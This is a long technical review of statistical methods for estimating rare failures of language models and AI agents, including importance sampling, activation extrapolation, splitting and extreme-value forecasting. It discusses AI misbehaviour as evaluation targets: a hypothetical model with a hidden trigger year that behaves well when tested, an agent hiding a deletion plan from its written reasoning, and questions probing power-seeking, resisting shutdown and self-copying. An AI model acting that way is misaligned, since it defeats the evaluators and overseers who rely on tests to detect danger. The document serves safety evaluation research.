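
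The remaining errors were heavily concentrated around particular numbers. On one problem, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. On another, 81% of the errors by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved the number 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find such values. They first filled the blanks at random and checked which versions the model got wrong. They then made the values in those versions more likely and repeated the process for ten rounds. They calculated the final estimate by reweighting samples from the resulting distribution, mixed with some of the original one.

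For Gemini and the problem with the number 35, this reduced the number of versions to test by a factor of 1.06 with a vote over four answers, 2.75 with eight and 156 with 16. Finding the right versions helped more as the model's behaviour on each version became more fixed. The factor of 156 was by far the best result, and the median reduction was about 4.6-fold over the 17 combinations of model and problem that still had failures at the largest vote.

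The cross-entropy method also needs some initial failures, because a round without any provides no useful information. Most of the failure rates in these experiments were above one in 10,000. At a rate of one in a million, a first round of 100,000 versions, the largest Kim and colleagues used, would have a 90% chance of finding none. Uesato and colleagues had rejected the method for their own agents because of this.

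### One target token in a small transformer

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studied failures that occur on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Their models were small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with one, two or four layers. They counted it as a "failure" when a model's top choice for the next token was a certain token. The decoder always picked the top choice, so the same input always gave the same output, and only the input was random.

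Wu and Hilton took inputs from eight distributions that they specified exactly, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or of random English words, with each token drawn independently. They measured the true rates with about four billion runs per distribution and model, then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs.

Two of the methods use the model's gradients to search for inputs that produce the target token. A gradient gives a rough estimate of how much the target's logit (the score from which the model computes a token's probability) would change if a different token were at a given position.

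The simpler search treats each position separately and makes helpful tokens more likely there. It can miss failures that depend on a combination, for example if the target comes up only when the last two tokens are the same. The other search changes one token at a time in a random walk over whole inputs. The walk visits inputs with probability

$$Q(x)\propto P(x)\,e^{\ell(x)/T},$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the target's logit. The setting $T$ controls how strongly the walk prefers high logits. If $T$ is too low, it stays with a few extreme inputs and misses other ways of producing the target. Both searches reweight the failures they find.

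The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, don't require finding a failure. They run the model on ordinary inputs, record some of its internal values, and estimate how often those values would give the target the highest logit. The cruder method records how far the target's logit falls below the highest one and fits a bell curve to these gaps.

The better method takes the activations just before the model's final step and splits each set into two parts. One part lies along a direction that matters for the target token, and the other is everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part, so about 65,000 runs give four billion combinations. It estimates the target's probability as the share of combinations that would produce it, using a sorting trick to avoid checking them one by one. The calculation assumes the two parts are independent,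 so that a combination from two different inputs is as realistic as one from a single input.

The table converts Wu and Hilton's average squared errors on a logarithmic scale into the factor by which an estimate was typically wrong.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7 | 9 | 9 |
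| Search by position | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Search over whole inputs | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The first row shows roughly what direct sampling would achieve, because 65,000 runs would almost never include a failure. Both searches did better than both activation methods. In the four-layer model, the search over whole inputs did best, perhaps because larger models react more to combinations of tokens.

Even so, it was typically wrong by a factor of five, and these figures overstate the methods' accuracy because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring, using a formula fitted to the true rates of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those rates in practice. On the other hand, ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* mentions more advanced sampling methods that might have beaten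 both searches. The researchers didn't try them because they were more interested in the activation methods.

### When a search has nothing to follow

ARC prefers the methods that did worse because in some cases no search is likely to succeed. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that checks each input for signs of the current year and behaves well unless it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but a capable model would probably notice that other details don't fit. It would then behave well, and the tester wouldn't learn whether the attempt had come close.

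In an extreme case from cryptography, a model outputs the SHA-256 hash (a scrambled 256-bit code) of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular hash, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate. If we treat the hash as random, it is one in $2^{256}$.

Hilton hopes for something similar inside the model that waits for 2032. Perhaps three neurons each check one detail, such as the president's name, and the model misbehaves if all three fire. If each fires independently on one input in 1,000, all three fire on one input in a billion. A developer could calculate this estimate without finding such an input, and could also train the model to lower it. Training a model to lower an estimate from an input search, by contrast, amounts to training on the failures the search has found.

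The estimate of one in a billion depends heavily on the assumption that the three neurons fire independently. In real documents from 2032, the details would all fit together, so the neurons would fire together and the model might misbehave nearly every time. The estimate would be far too low for that year, but it would still be a useful warning, because a model without this mechanism would presumably get a much lower estimate.

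The independence assumption also caused errors in the experiments. When Wu and Hilton gave the recombination method many more samples, its accuracy levelled off below that of the searches. Parulekar and Liu found that the method tends to overestimate the rates of rare tokens, while the searches often find no failing input for the rarest ones and so estimate their rates as zero.

Their own method, which the next section explains, copies promising activations instead of recombining them. It was more accurate than recombination in the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because it tended to overestimate. Overestimating may be the better error when an action can't be undone, although it could also lead a developer to hold back a safe model.

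ARC has since tried to do without sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use a network's weights to calculate how the averages, correlations and higher-order statistics of its activations change from layer to layer. With the compute needed for 5,695 direct samples, they estimated probabilities of about two in a million with an error of less than 30%. That many direct samples would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

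But these were simple networks with random weights and random numbers as inputs. A check for the year 2032 would come from training, and Wu and colleagues expect that methods for trained networks will need information about how training shaped them. Hilton concedes that it may be infeasible to detect a deliberately hidden trigger without being told where to look.

### A rate under which distribution?

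All of these estimates depend on $P(x)$, the probability of each situation in ordinary use. The driving tracks, arithmetic problems and strings of tokens had specified distributions. Nobody can specify the distribution of everything an agent may encounter at work, which includes other people's decisions and future events.

One member of Hilton's audience asked why a failure rate under an ordinary distribution should be informative about a very different one. Another asked how anyone could find a distribution that contains triggers nobody has thought of. Hilton answered that any attempt to train a model on difficult cases has to come up with plausible cases first. He also suggested randomising whatever the tester doesn't know. For example, a tester who can't guess the president in 2032 can use different names in many documents, so that at least a few will convince the model.

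Wu and Hilton add that a formal distribution can be complex, such as the output of another language model, and that the failure could be any event a third model can detect. To catch a model that behaves well only when tested, they propose a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input a nonzero probability. Failure would then have to be defined so strictly that no model could fail by accident.

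These replies make a good case for using such estimates to detect hidden dangers, but they don't supply a real-world failure rate. Suppose two testers give Hilton's model convincing documents with randomly chosen years, one from a range of 20 years and the other from a range of 2,000. They will measure failure rates of 5% and 0.05% for the same model. Neither is its real-world rate, which will be zero before 2032 and 100% during 2032.

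*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* tests models on short strings of tokens, chosen by a random procedure based on another model's vocabulary. Changing that other model changed the estimated rates by a factor of up to about 100. For example, Qwen3.8-27B got stuck repeating itself on 5% of prompts with one choice and 0.09% with another. The paper therefore presents its figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as rates to expect in use.

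Logs of ordinary use are a better guide to how often familiar situations arise, but they can't show how often an agent will meet new ones.

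## Copying runs that move towards failure

Splitting is a way to estimate a failure rate without altering the model or the situations it meets. The evaluator starts many runs of the target model, pauses them partway, copies the runs that have moved towards failure, and drops some of the others. Each copy continues with its own random draws and counts for only a fraction of the run it came from, so the copying doesn't inflate the rate.

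The storage agent from the second section deletes a production volume in one run out of a million. A credential fails in one run out of 100. The agent then has a one in 60 chance of finding a token, a one in 100 chance of mistaking the volume for a copy, and a 60% chance of deleting it. An evaluator could start 1,000 runs, save the ten or so in which the credential fails, and copy each of them about 100 times. About 17 of the 1,000 copies will find the token. After two more rounds of copying, the evaluator has estimated all four probabilities with 4,000 runs. If runs that reach the same step are equally likely to end in deletion, the product of the four estimates has a relative error of about 50%. Direct sampling would need about four million runs to match that error.

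Splitting works here without altering the simulator, unlike importance sampling. The credential fails as rarely as before, but the evaluator gets many continuations of each run in which it fails.

### From neutrons to earthquakes

The idea, called splitting, comes from physics and began with unpublished work by John von Neumann during the Manhattan Project, according to *Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic β-plane turbulence* (2020). In the 1950s, Kahn and Harris used it to study how particles pass through matter, and Rosenbluth and Rosenbluth used it to study the shapes of long molecules, as *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) recounts. Very few neutrons get through a thick shield, so a plain simulation mostly follows neutrons that the shield absorbs. *Generational variance reduction in Monte Carlo criticality simulations* (2023) describes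 a version in which the program ranks simulated neutrons by importance, deletes the lowest-ranked and replaces them with new continuations of the others, which brings the neutrons closer and closer to a detector.

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced subset simulation in 2001 to estimate how likely tall buildings and bridges are to fail in an earthquake. It is a form of the older technique, as *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) points out. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, explains the arithmetic with coin tosses. Twenty heads in a row have a chance of about one in a million, but this is a product of twenty chances of one in two, and each of those is easy to measure. In general, if every failure passes through $m$ stages and $p_i$ is the chance of reaching stage $i$ from the one before, then

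$$p = p_1\times p_2\times\dots\times p_m.$$

If $n$ independent runs measure each factor, the squared relative errors nearly add up:

$$(\text{relative error})^2\approx\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1-p_i}{n\,p_i}.$$

Subset simulation often uses stages that one run in ten passes, so estimating a failure rate of one in a million takes six stages. With 1,000 runs per stage, each stage adds 0.009 to the squared relative error. The total is 0.054, which gives a relative error of about 23%. Direct sampling would need about 18 million runs to match the accuracy of these 6,000. Dividing the same 6,000 runs among three stages of one in 100 would give an error of about 39%, because each stage would produce only about 20 successes. Dividing them among twelve stages of about one in three would again give about 23%, so finer stages barely reduce the error.

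*Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) describes two ways of making the copies. In the first, every run that passes stage $i$ gets a fixed number of copies, $R_i$. If $N_0$ runs start and $N_m$ copies reach the failure, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{N_m}{N_0\,R_1R_2\cdots R_{m-1}}.$$

The runs can then die out or become too numerous to manage. In the second method, called fixed effort, the program draws the same number of runs at every stage from those that passed the previous stage.

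The 23% error is for an ideal case in which each run is an independent draw from all the runs that could have reached its stage. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014) states this assumption explicitly, and copies usually violate it. If 100 of the first 1,000 runs pass, the 1,000 runs of the second stage start from only 100 different histories. This does no harm if all 100 are equally likely to fail later. But if all the later risk comes from one in 100 of the runs that pass, the first 1,000 runs will contain an average of one such run. There is a 37% chance that they contain none, in which case the estimate will be zero no matter how many copies the evaluator makes.

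Someone also has to decide where the stages lie, which *Global sensitivity analysis of rare event probabilities* (2021) calls a major challenge of the method. For a building, the sway of the roof provides a scale, and subset simulation sets its thresholds along it as it goes, so that the worst tenth of the runs always crosses the next one. An unfinished text has no such obvious scale.

### Weighted Ensemble for language models

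In October 2026, Liu and colleagues applied Weighted Ensemble, a form of splitting, to language models. Huber and Kim introduced this method in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other.

Suppose an evaluator starts 1,000 answers to the same prompt, each with a weight of 0.001. The model extends every answer by a few tokens, and their weights stay the same. The evaluator then groups the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. Perhaps 990 look harmless and ten seem to be moving towards failure.

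Each group now gets the same number of places, here 500. To fill each place, the evaluator draws a partial answer from the group at random, with probability proportional to the answer's weight, and copies it. The ten suspicious answers get about 50 copies each, and about 60% of the harmless-looking ones disappear. The copies in each group share the group's total weight equally. The suspicious group had a weight of 0.01, so each of its 500 copies now weighs 0.00002, while each copy in the other group weighs 0.00198.

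The evaluator repeats these steps until the answers are complete, then adds up the weights of the harmful ones to get the estimate. If the evaluator stopped copying after this round and five of the 500 suspicious copies turned out to be harmful, those five would add 0.0001, or one in 10,000, to the estimate.

On average, the estimate equals the true rate whatever the grouping. Take a partial answer with weight $w$, in a group with total weight $W$ and $n$ places. Each place goes to this answer with probability $w/W$ and then carries a weight of $W/n$, so the expected weight of its copies is

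$$n\times\frac{w}{W}\times\frac{W}{n}=w.$$

Copying and dropping therefore preserve the weight of every partial answer on average. Extending an answer also leaves its chance of failure unchanged on average, as the second section showed. If we multiply each answer's weight by its chance of failure and add up the results, the total starts at $p$ and, on average, stays there. At the end every chance is 0 or 1 and the total is the estimate, so the estimate equals $p$ on average. This holds even if the evaluator changes the grouping rule halfway through, as long as the new rule uses only what has happened so far.

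A bad grouping still makes the estimates vary more. Filling the places of one group adds

$$\frac{W^2}{n}\,V$$

to the variance, where $V$ is the variance of the failure chances within the group. If all its members have the same chance, $V$ is zero and it makes no difference which of them survive. But if a group has 100 places for 100 equally weighted answers, and only one of them is heading for failure, there is a 37% chance that the evaluator drops that one. The budget then goes to continuing harmless answers.

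Liu and colleagues tried two signs of progress. One was the judge's score for the unfinished text, which carries little information when the text is only a few words long. The other was the model's internal activations, which may reflect where a text is heading before the words do. Their main version first sorted the texts into 12 groups by how similar their activations were, then later switched to the judge's score.

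### Many failures with few ancestors

The first test used the toxic children's stories from the fourth section, in which a small model adds 20 tokens to an opening. For a story in which a girl finds a huge cabinet, about a million direct samples gave a reference rate of 1.24 toxic continuations per 100,000. Only about 13 of the samples were toxic, so this rate could easily be off by a quarter.

Liu and colleagues made about 40 Weighted Ensemble estimates, each using 14,336 continuations. In the best of the three settings they selected for comparison, the estimates averaged 1.29 in 100,000, very close to the reference. But their standard deviation was 2.00 in 100,000, larger than the rate itself, so a single estimate is of little use. Direct sampling with the same number of continuations would have had a standard deviation of about 2.9 in 100,000, so it would need about twice as many continuations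 to match the precision of Weighted Ensemble.

Around 77% of the final continuations were toxic, or about 11,000 per estimate. Even so, the estimates varied as much as a direct count with fewer than one expected toxic continuation. This is probably because most of the 11,000 descended from the same few early fragments. The effective sample size was 752, but it depends only on the weights, so it didn't reflect this shared ancestry.

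The table shows the gain over direct sampling for all four story openings. A gain of 2 means the method needs half as many samples, and a gain of 0.2 means it needs five times as many.

| Opening | Reference rate, per 100,000 | Selected groupings by activations | Grouping by judge's score only | Random grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Once upon a time, there was a" | 2.19 | 2.0 to 6.9 | 24 | 0.21 |
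| A girl finds a cabinet | 1.24 | 1.0 to 2.2 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| A rhinoceros in a forest | 4.39 | 1.0 to 1.3 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Two friends at play | 9.06 | 5.6 to 57 | 1.8 | 0.33 |

Random grouping was worse than direct sampling every time. For the cabinet story, 91% of its estimates were zero.

The gain of 24 is misleading. Liu and colleagues calculated the gains from how much the estimates varied, and the estimates varied little because nearly all of them were too low. The average estimate was 88% below the reference. This is the same silent error as with path B in the fourth section. The rare high estimates that would offset the low ones never came up in 40 attempts.

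The selected groupings also look better than an evaluator could expect from choosing one in advance. Liu and colleagues tried 32 settings for each opening. For the first opening, the average estimates ranged from 94% too low to 209% too high, and an evaluator without a reference rate could not have known which to trust. One setting did fairly well throughout, with averages that differed from the reference by 4% to 31%. It grouped texts by the final layer's activations, averaged over all tokens so far, and switched to the judge's score after eight tokens.

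One of the continuations flagged as toxic was about a "stubborn donkey". Its toxicity score fell from −1.2 to −4.1, then rose to 0.7 and 6.3 as the donkey tried to put his head out of a hole. A copy that continued with "and kick it" scored 9.3, above the limit of 7. A method that kept only the highest-scoring texts at each stage would probably have dropped this story early. Most readers wouldn't call the story toxic. Splitting makes many copies of whatever the judge scores highly, and it estimates how often the judge flags a text, including false alarms.

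Copying helped less with harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. For a disinformation request with a failure rate of 2.6%, 2.9% of the final answers were harmful, so copying had barely raised the share of failures. For this request and one about racial discrimination, its estimates varied about as much as direct counts would have. For a request about drugs, with a failure rate of 0.25%, they varied less than half as much as direct counts would have. Still, its average estimates were closer to the reference than the steering method's for all 12 combinations of model and request.

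Unlike sampling from an altered model, Weighted Ensemble takes all its text from the target model, so the same sample remains usable when the definition of failure changes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity limit for the rhinoceros story, the steering estimate was far off, but the Weighted Ensemble estimate using final-layer activations was still within 3% of the reference.

### Copying prompts and activations

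A copied partial answer soon diverges from the original because the model draws new tokens. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, copying a prompt produces nothing new. Subset simulation therefore changes each copy slightly and keeps the change only if the result still passes the current threshold. The copies remain similar to each other, and *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) mentions this dependence between samples as a drawback of the method.

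*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026) uses this approach in a method called RareTrap, which estimates how often a model writes at extreme length or gets stuck repeating itself. RareTrap computes each prompt from 200 random numbers, which it can change a little at a time. It runs 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 with the longest answers, makes 900 variations whose answers are at least as long as the shortest answer it kept, and repeats. Because it needs only prompts and answers, it also works on models whose internals are secret. The tests covered ten open-weight models and two frontier models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

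With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118, then 20,000. After 3,700 runs, an estimated 3.35 in 10,000 answers had at least 20,000 tokens. Sampling directly 3,700 times would have produced about one such answer. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3% after 1,900 runs. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest answers, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance and the user would have seen no text.

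The figure of "as few as 200 evaluations" in the paper's abstract applies only to failures on at least 10% of prompts. RareTrap first counts the failures among 200 prompts and, if it finds 20 or more, stops before doing any splitting. This happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models. The other 24 took between 1,900 and 3,700 runs.

The researchers compared the average of five RareTrap estimates with direct sampling in four cases, and the two agreed. The researchers make no claim about accuracy at much lower rates. The rates apply to an artificial distribution of prompts, not to deployment.

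In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu published Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), which copies activations to estimate how often a given token becomes a small transformer's top choice on random inputs. Wu and Hilton had tested their searches on the same task. For each set of activations, GA-AMLS measures how far the target token's logit falls short of the highest one. It discards the sets with the largest shortfalls and copies the rest. It then randomly changes each copy without letting the shortfall exceed the current limit, and repeats these steps until the shortfall is zero.

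Small steps are possible in activations but not in text, where changing one token can have a large effect. Estimates of zero are therefore less of a problem for GA-AMLS than for the searches over inputs. However, the activations it reaches may not correspond to any real input. The random steps follow a distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted to activations from ordinary inputs, and the estimate is unbiased only if that distribution is right. For strings of hexadecimal characters, the distribution fitted extreme activations poorly, and some estimates were far too low. Overall, the estimates were less biased than those from recombining activations, but their errors varied more from token to token.

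### What splitting needs from an agent

The evaluator must be able to save a run and continue it many times. Saving the agent's text is easy, but each copy also needs its own files, databases and simulated colleagues, all in the state they were in when the run was saved. This is feasible if the environment runs on a virtual machine and a language model plays the people, but impossible if the agent has contacted a real server or person, because nobody can restore them to their earlier state. The copies don't have to repeat the beginning of the run, which can save hours of work.

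Splitting also needs a visible sign of progress towards harm. AISI's judge recorded how far each model went towards an attack, and its scale could define the stages. GPT-5.5, for example, sometimes developed an attack but never attempted to deliver it. An evaluator could save those runs just after the attack was ready, copy each a thousand times and see whether any copy tries to deliver it. The longest answers in the Weighted Ensemble tests had only 256 tokens, so it is uncertain how well splitting would work for agents that write tens of thousands.

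If the sign of progress covers only one path to the harm, the estimate may leave out the others, just as the lopsided proposal in the fourth section usually missed path B. An estimate of zero is also hard to interpret, because the rule of three gives no valid bound when 1,000 copies descend from a handful of runs.

Splitting does little to help with a sudden decision. An agent might do the same harmless work in every run and then, at the last step, delete the volume with a probability of one in a million. Until that step, every partial run has the same chance of failure, so none is more worth copying than another. The evaluator still has to simulate the last step about a million times to see one deletion, and only avoids repeating the earlier work.

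A decision that looks sudden may have developed earlier without showing in the agent's text. For example, an agent that plans a deletion but keeps the plan out of its written reasoning would look harmless until the end to an evaluator who reads only the text. If the agent's activations change before its text does, grouping runs by their activations could still work, although this requires access to the model's internals.

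An altered model is the better tool when the decision falls within a few tokens. Evaluators could also combine the two methods, using splitting to estimate how often the agent reaches the decision point and an altered model to estimate how often it fails from there.

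## Forecasting failures from smaller samples

An evaluator who has tested an agent in 1,000 situations without a failure may need to predict what will happen in a million. Altered models, searches and splitting all try to produce failures. The evaluator can instead forecast failures without observing any, by measuring how close each tested situation came to a failure and extrapolating the pattern to untested situations.

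### How close an input came to failure

Suppose a model would comply with one dangerous request once in a trillion attempts and with another once in three. If each is tried once and the model refuses both, the test doesn't show this difference. Jones and colleagues therefore use the elicitation probability $p(x)$, the probability that a fixed input $x$ produces the harmful behaviour. For an agent, $x$ is everything it has seen by a decision point, so $p(x)$ is its failure rate from that point on.

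The highest elicitation probabilities matter most for deployment. Let $Q_p(n)$ be the value that one input in $n$ reaches:

$$\Pr_x\big[p(x)\ge Q_p(n)\big]=\frac{1}{n}.$$

At least one of $n$ randomly drawn inputs has a 63% chance of reaching $Q_p(n)$, so $Q_p(n)$ serves as a forecast of the highest value among them. A test of 1,000 inputs can give a rough estimate of $Q_p(1{,}000)$, but estimating $Q_p(1{,}000{,}000)$ from it requires extrapolation.

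### Extending the line

Elicitation probabilities can differ by dozens of orders of magnitude and can't exceed 1, so a straight line through the raw values would soon give impossible results. Jones and colleagues first convert each one into a score,

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises with $p$ and has no upper limit. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of inputs that score above $\psi$. They assume that for high scores the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line,

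$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b,$$

with a negative slope $a$ and an intercept $b$. They fit both to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to $1/n$ and solving for the score gives the forecast, which they then convert back into a probability:

$$Q_\psi(n)=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad Q_p(n)=e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}.$$

For example, an evaluator might measure an agent's probability of deleting a production volume in 1,000 situations. Suppose the fitted line puts one situation in 100 at $10^{-8}$ or higher and one in 1,000 at $10^{-4}$ or higher. Then $a$ is −3.32 and $b$ is −14.28. For a million situations, $\ln n$ is 13.82, the forecast score is −0.14, and the forecast probability is 32%. With this slope, the exponent of 10 in the forecast probability halves each time the number of situations grows tenfold.

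| Situations | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability | Chance of at least one deletion, with one run each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 6% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 44% |
| 1,000,000 | 32% | 99.7% |

The last column uses the average elicitation probability under the fitted line, which is 5.7 in a million. Across 100,000 situations, the chance of at least one deletion is much higher than the highest probability for any single situation, because the many situations with lower probabilities add to the risk. An ordinary test with one run in each of 1,000 situations would almost certainly have found no deletions.

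### Why the tail might be straight

The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, compare its main result to the central limit theorem. Averages of many independent values tend towards a bell curve whatever the values' own distribution, under mild conditions. Similarly, for most well-known distributions, the values above a high threshold $u$ tend towards one family of curves:

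$$\Pr(X>x\mid X>u)\approx\left(1+\gamma\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\gamma}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\gamma$ the shape. If $\gamma$ is positive, the tail is heavy and extreme values are relatively common. If it is negative, there is a highest possible value. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the formula becomes $e^{-(x-u)/\sigma}$, whose logarithm is a straight line. Jones and colleagues assume this case for their scores and call their approach the Gumbel-tail method, after the distribution that the maximum then follows.

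The theory doesn't determine which of the three shapes applies. Jones and colleagues argue for the straight line by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computation used. Trying more inputs and keeping the worst is a bit like using more computation to find a harmful one. The analogy makes this assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

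The shape matters a great deal when forecasting far beyond the sample. Suppose the curve in the example still passes through the values for one situation in 100 and one in 1,000. The forecast for a million situations is then 2% if $\gamma$ is −0.2, 32% if it is zero and 97% if it is 0.2. Ten scores can't distinguish these cases, because an estimate of $\gamma$ from ten values has a standard error of about 0.3. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes that researchers commit in advance to a set of checks, including whether the curve fits and whether the estimated shape stays the same when the threshold moves. These checks can expose a bad fit within the data, but as Engelke and colleagues stress, there is no information where there are no data, so any guarantee there needs further assumptions.

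### Forecasts of misuse and misaligned choices

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological threats. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 requests for each. The researchers targeted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the actual highest values among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

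They also forecast choices an agent might make without a malicious user. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100,000 system prompts, such as instructions to act as a medical or sales assistant. It then answered 107 multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere.

As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, so typical inputs affected the forecast as much as extreme ones. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into the factor by which a forecast was typically wrong.

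| Forecast | Straight tail | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 47 | 235 |
| Misuse: share of requests above a set probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful output | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned choices: highest elicitation probability | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts above 50% | 11 | 12,500 |

The factor of 47 matters less than it seems to, because many of the true values were extremely small, and confusing $10^{-30}$ with $10^{-28}$ has no practical consequences. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. It was too low, the more dangerous error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

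Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one sentence or keyword, because it can be calculated from a model's token probabilities without sampling. This leaves out every other way of giving the same harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. The forecasts of the highest probability were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, while using the highest value from the test was wrong by a factor of three. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast correctly exceeded 50% three quarters of the time.

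An agent's decision to delete data is probably closer to this last experiment, because the agent can delete data in many ways. Measuring the probability of deletion takes many replays at each decision point. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the number of replays by stopping early on inputs that are clearly not among the ten most dangerous.

The longest extrapolation in these tests of forecasting the highest value was 900-fold, from 100 requests to 90,000. Jones and colleagues expect forecasts for billions of requests to need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 inputs to a billion is a millionfold step, and a bend in the tail too slight to see over a factor of 900 could matter a lot over a factor of a million.

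### Harm from unseen requests

Angell and colleagues avoid the reliance on fixed sentences, since importance sampling gives them the rate of harmful answers of any kind to each request. They used these rates to forecast harm from requests outside the test. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of requests with a rate of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new requests has a higher rate is

$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

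For example, if one tested request in 500 has a rate above 10%, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 1,000 new requests does too. Angell and colleagues took $F$ directly from the tested requests without fitting a curve. They split the 7,725 paraphrases from the fourth section at random, used 30% as the test and forecast the worst rates among the other 70%. The forecasts matched well at different values of $\tau$.

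This task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first. Each request also had 25 rewordings, so a random split almost certainly put versions of every request in both groups, making the "unseen" requests new wordings of ones in the first group. Without a fitted curve, the method also can't forecast a rate higher than any in the test, because $F(\tau)$ is then 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of requests.

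Averaging the same rates over the tested requests gives a forecast of average harm. This average can be as hard to estimate as the worst case. If one request in 1,000 has a rate of 28% and the others have a rate of one in a million, that one request accounts for more than 99% of the harm. A test of 300 requests would have a 74% chance of missing it.

### More attempts at the same input

Risk also grows when people repeat the same request, or when an agent meets the same situation many times. The share of inputs that still haven't caused a failure after $k$ attempts is $\mathbb{E}_x[(1-p(x))^k]$, which depends on the averages of $p$, $p^2$ and so on up to $p^k$. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that $n$ attempts per input reveal only the first $n$ of these averages, no matter how many inputs the evaluator tests.

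For example, agents A and B from the first section look the same with one run per situation, but over many attempts A will fail in far more situations than B.

Singh and Singh measured the resulting uncertainty on a public record of 10,000 attempts at each of several hundred mathematics and programming problems. They tested how precisely 16 attempts per problem could determine the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. In four cases, the highest share compatible with the data was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. Using 64 attempts per problem determined the share almost exactly in one of the four cases.

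*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) makes such forecasts from few attempts by assuming that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. This assumption supplies the averages missing from the attempts. The assumption may be good, but two evaluators can choose different curves that fit the same results equally well and give different forecasts for 1,000 attempts.

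### Where the straight line goes wrong

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the Gumbel-tail method on real messages to chatbots that a public dataset marks as toxic. The elicitation probability was the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test messages, the forecast was too low for each of the eleven models at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast did worst, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Picking the worst size exaggerates the problem, and Jones and colleagues never used as few as 44 messages. However, the test used real messages rather than ones written for the experiment.

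Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three sources, including chance and curvature. Chance in which inputs the test includes makes a forecast from ten scores too high on average, which may partly explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. Curvature can push the forecast either way. When Schwarzer and Niekum forecast other measures, such as reply length, from 5,000 messages, four of five forecasts were too high on average, perhaps because some of the measures were approaching an upper limit. So an evaluator can't correct the method by always adding the same safety margin.

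The third source of failure is a rare kind of dangerous input that is missing from the test. Schwarzer and Niekum built this into a game in which a small model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were strong attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of nearly 60. When the test contained only the mildest kind of prompt and the deployment only the other kinds, the factor rose to about 5,000.

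That last change also broke the assumption that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't study such shifts but acknowledge that attackers may adapt their requests to the model. They suggest drawing test inputs from past use and updating the forecast during deployment. Even a close match in ordinary use may not be enough, because Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their most extreme values.

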